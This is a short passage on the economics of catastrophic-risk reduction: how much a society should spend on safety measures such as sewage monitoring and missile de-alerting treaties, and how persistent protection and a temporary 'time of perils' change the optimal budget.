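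Trammell and Aschenbrenner's Kuznets curve requires more safety spending than the bottom row, because people have to give up a growing share of output for safety as the underlying danger grows. If the second-decade risk without spending were 16% instead of 8%, the society would need to spend $360 billion to keep the risk at 1%.

Some protection lasts after people have paid for it. If each $90 billion halved the risk in both decades, a fourth halving would still be worth almost $100 billion, so the society should spend $360 billion at the start and nothing afterwards. Real measures differ in how much continued spending they need. Shulman and Thornley's sewage monitoring would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run, so running it would account for 85% of its cost over ten years. A treaty that takes missiles off high alert may cost little to maintain, but it protects people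 only as long as governments keep to it.

A danger that will fade by itself can also justify a larger budget now, at least for someone who values later generations as well as the next 40 years. In an earlier example, a short time of perils made reducing this century's risk 160 times as valuable as it would be if the danger never ended. If the loss in the first decade were 160 times as large, the society should pay for ten halvings instead of three, raising the first-decade budget from $270 billion to $900 billion.
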